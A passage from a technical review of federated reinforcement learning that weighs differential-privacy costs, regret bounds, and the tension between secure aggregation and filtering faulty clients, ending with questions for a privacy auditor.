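| 0.001 | 73.5 | 63% |
| 0.01 | 35 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 20.3 | 2% |

No setting both stopped the attack and kept most of the reward. The results were similar for two other robots. But the federation had only three clients, which is close to the worst case for noise, and the table gives amounts of noise rather than values of ε.

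*PQ-FRL* (Dai, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds differential privacy to federated training for drones that support mobile computing. The noise added for privacy can make a good client's update look bad, so the server also receives a privacy-protected measure of each client's reward and uses it to weight the updates. Dai, Xie and colleagues report that performance held up in simulation under strict privacy budgets.

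Rio and colleagues give clearer figures for how much privacy reduces performance, though they didn't test a federation. On a pole-balancing task, privacy barely reduced performance until ε fell to about 1. In one version of a harder task, insulin dosing for simulated diabetic patients, the score fell from 99.5 without privacy to 20.7 at ε ≈ 38 and −24.9 at ε ≈ 8. In the other version, it rose from 78.9 to 109.9 at ε ≈ 38, then fell to 17.2 at ε ≈ 8. Rio and colleagues call the impact on the dosing tasks limited, which doesn't fit these drops.

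Theory also suggests that the effect of privacy on regret depends on who adds the noise. *Differentially Private Regret Minimization in Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (Chowdhury and Zhou, 2021) shows that if a trusted centre adds the noise, privacy adds a term to the regret that becomes relatively small as training goes on, but if each user's device adds it, privacy multiplies the regret. *Improved regret bounds in tabular RL under local differential privacy* (2026) proves that when devices add the noise, regret over K episodes grows as √K/ε for ε of at most 1. The average loss per episode is then proportional to 1/(ε√K), so training with ε = 0.1 needs 100 times as many episodes as training with ε = 1 to reach the same average loss.

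In *Federated Linear Contextual Bandits with User-level Differential Privacy*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove that, under some conditions, local protection in federated bandit problems multiplies regret by at least the smaller of 1/ε and the number of clients. Under other conditions, the factor is at least the square root of that number.

Noise can disrupt a particular attack even when the formal privacy guarantee is very weak. In a test on genetic data in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026), an attack scored 53 per cent against an unprotected model and 38 per cent at ε = 200, a value too high to give a meaningful formal guarantee. The model still scored 83 to 85 per cent when clients made one or five local passes over their data, and about 80 per cent with 20 passes, but it was nearly useless at ε = 10.

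### Hiding updates from a server that has to check them

Secure aggregation conflicts with the defences against faulty clients. FedPG-BR's filter compares the clients' gradients, and the aggregation rules in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also take each client's update as input. In the earlier example, seven honest gradients near 0.44 and three false ones near −1.1 averaged −0.02. A server that received only the average couldn't detect the false gradients.

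One compromise is to add up the updates securely in small groups and compare the groups' averages. This works if few clients are faulty. If 5 per cent are faulty, about 60 per cent of groups of ten contain only honest clients. If 30 per cent are faulty, only 3 per cent do. Even in groups of two, only 49 per cent would be fully honest, so a filter can't rely on an honest majority of groups.

Noise also makes it harder for filters to detect false updates. If each client in the example added noise with a standard deviation of 1, the honest gradients would be spread over several units and the false ones would no longer stand out. Clipping, however, helps against faults. If three of ten clients reverse their gradients and multiply them by 2.5, clipping every update to the length of an honest one keeps the average pointing in the right direction, at 0.4 times its proper size. If the server can't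 see the updates, it can't check that clients have clipped them, but clients can attach a cryptographic proof, which takes extra computation.

Trusted hardware is the most direct solution, because the filter can inspect individual updates inside the enclave. Dai and colleagues' reward signals do not protect against a dishonest client, which could report a high reward along with a false update.

### Questions for an auditor

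Some published privacy claims would fail an audit. Guo and colleagues state that the part of the network their clients share doesn't reveal sensitive information about the task, but clients train that part on their own rewards and transitions, so the claim needs a proof or at least a test. *Federated Deep Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Robotic-Assisted Surgery* treats differences between policies as a sign of privacy, but a policy that had memorised its hospital's patients could also differ a lot from the shared one. The paper's formula for ε includes neither a clipping limit nor the number of rounds.

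An auditor should ask:

1. **Who is the training private from?** The server, the other clients and people who use the finished policy all see different things.
2. **What leaves each client?** The answer should include counts, rewards and skipped uploads as well as gradients, and how many trajectories go into each message.
3. **Is there a proof, or did an attack merely fail?** If an attack failed, did the testers adapt it to the defence?
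4. **What are ε and δ for the whole of training, and what unit do they protect?** The total should cover every round and any earlier runs used to choose settings.
5. **Who clips the updates and adds the noise, and who checks that they did?**
6. **How many clients take part in each round, and how many would have to collude to expose another?**
7. **How does the server find faulty clients if it can't see their updates?**
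8. **How well does the policy work at the stated ε, compared with one that a client trains alone?**
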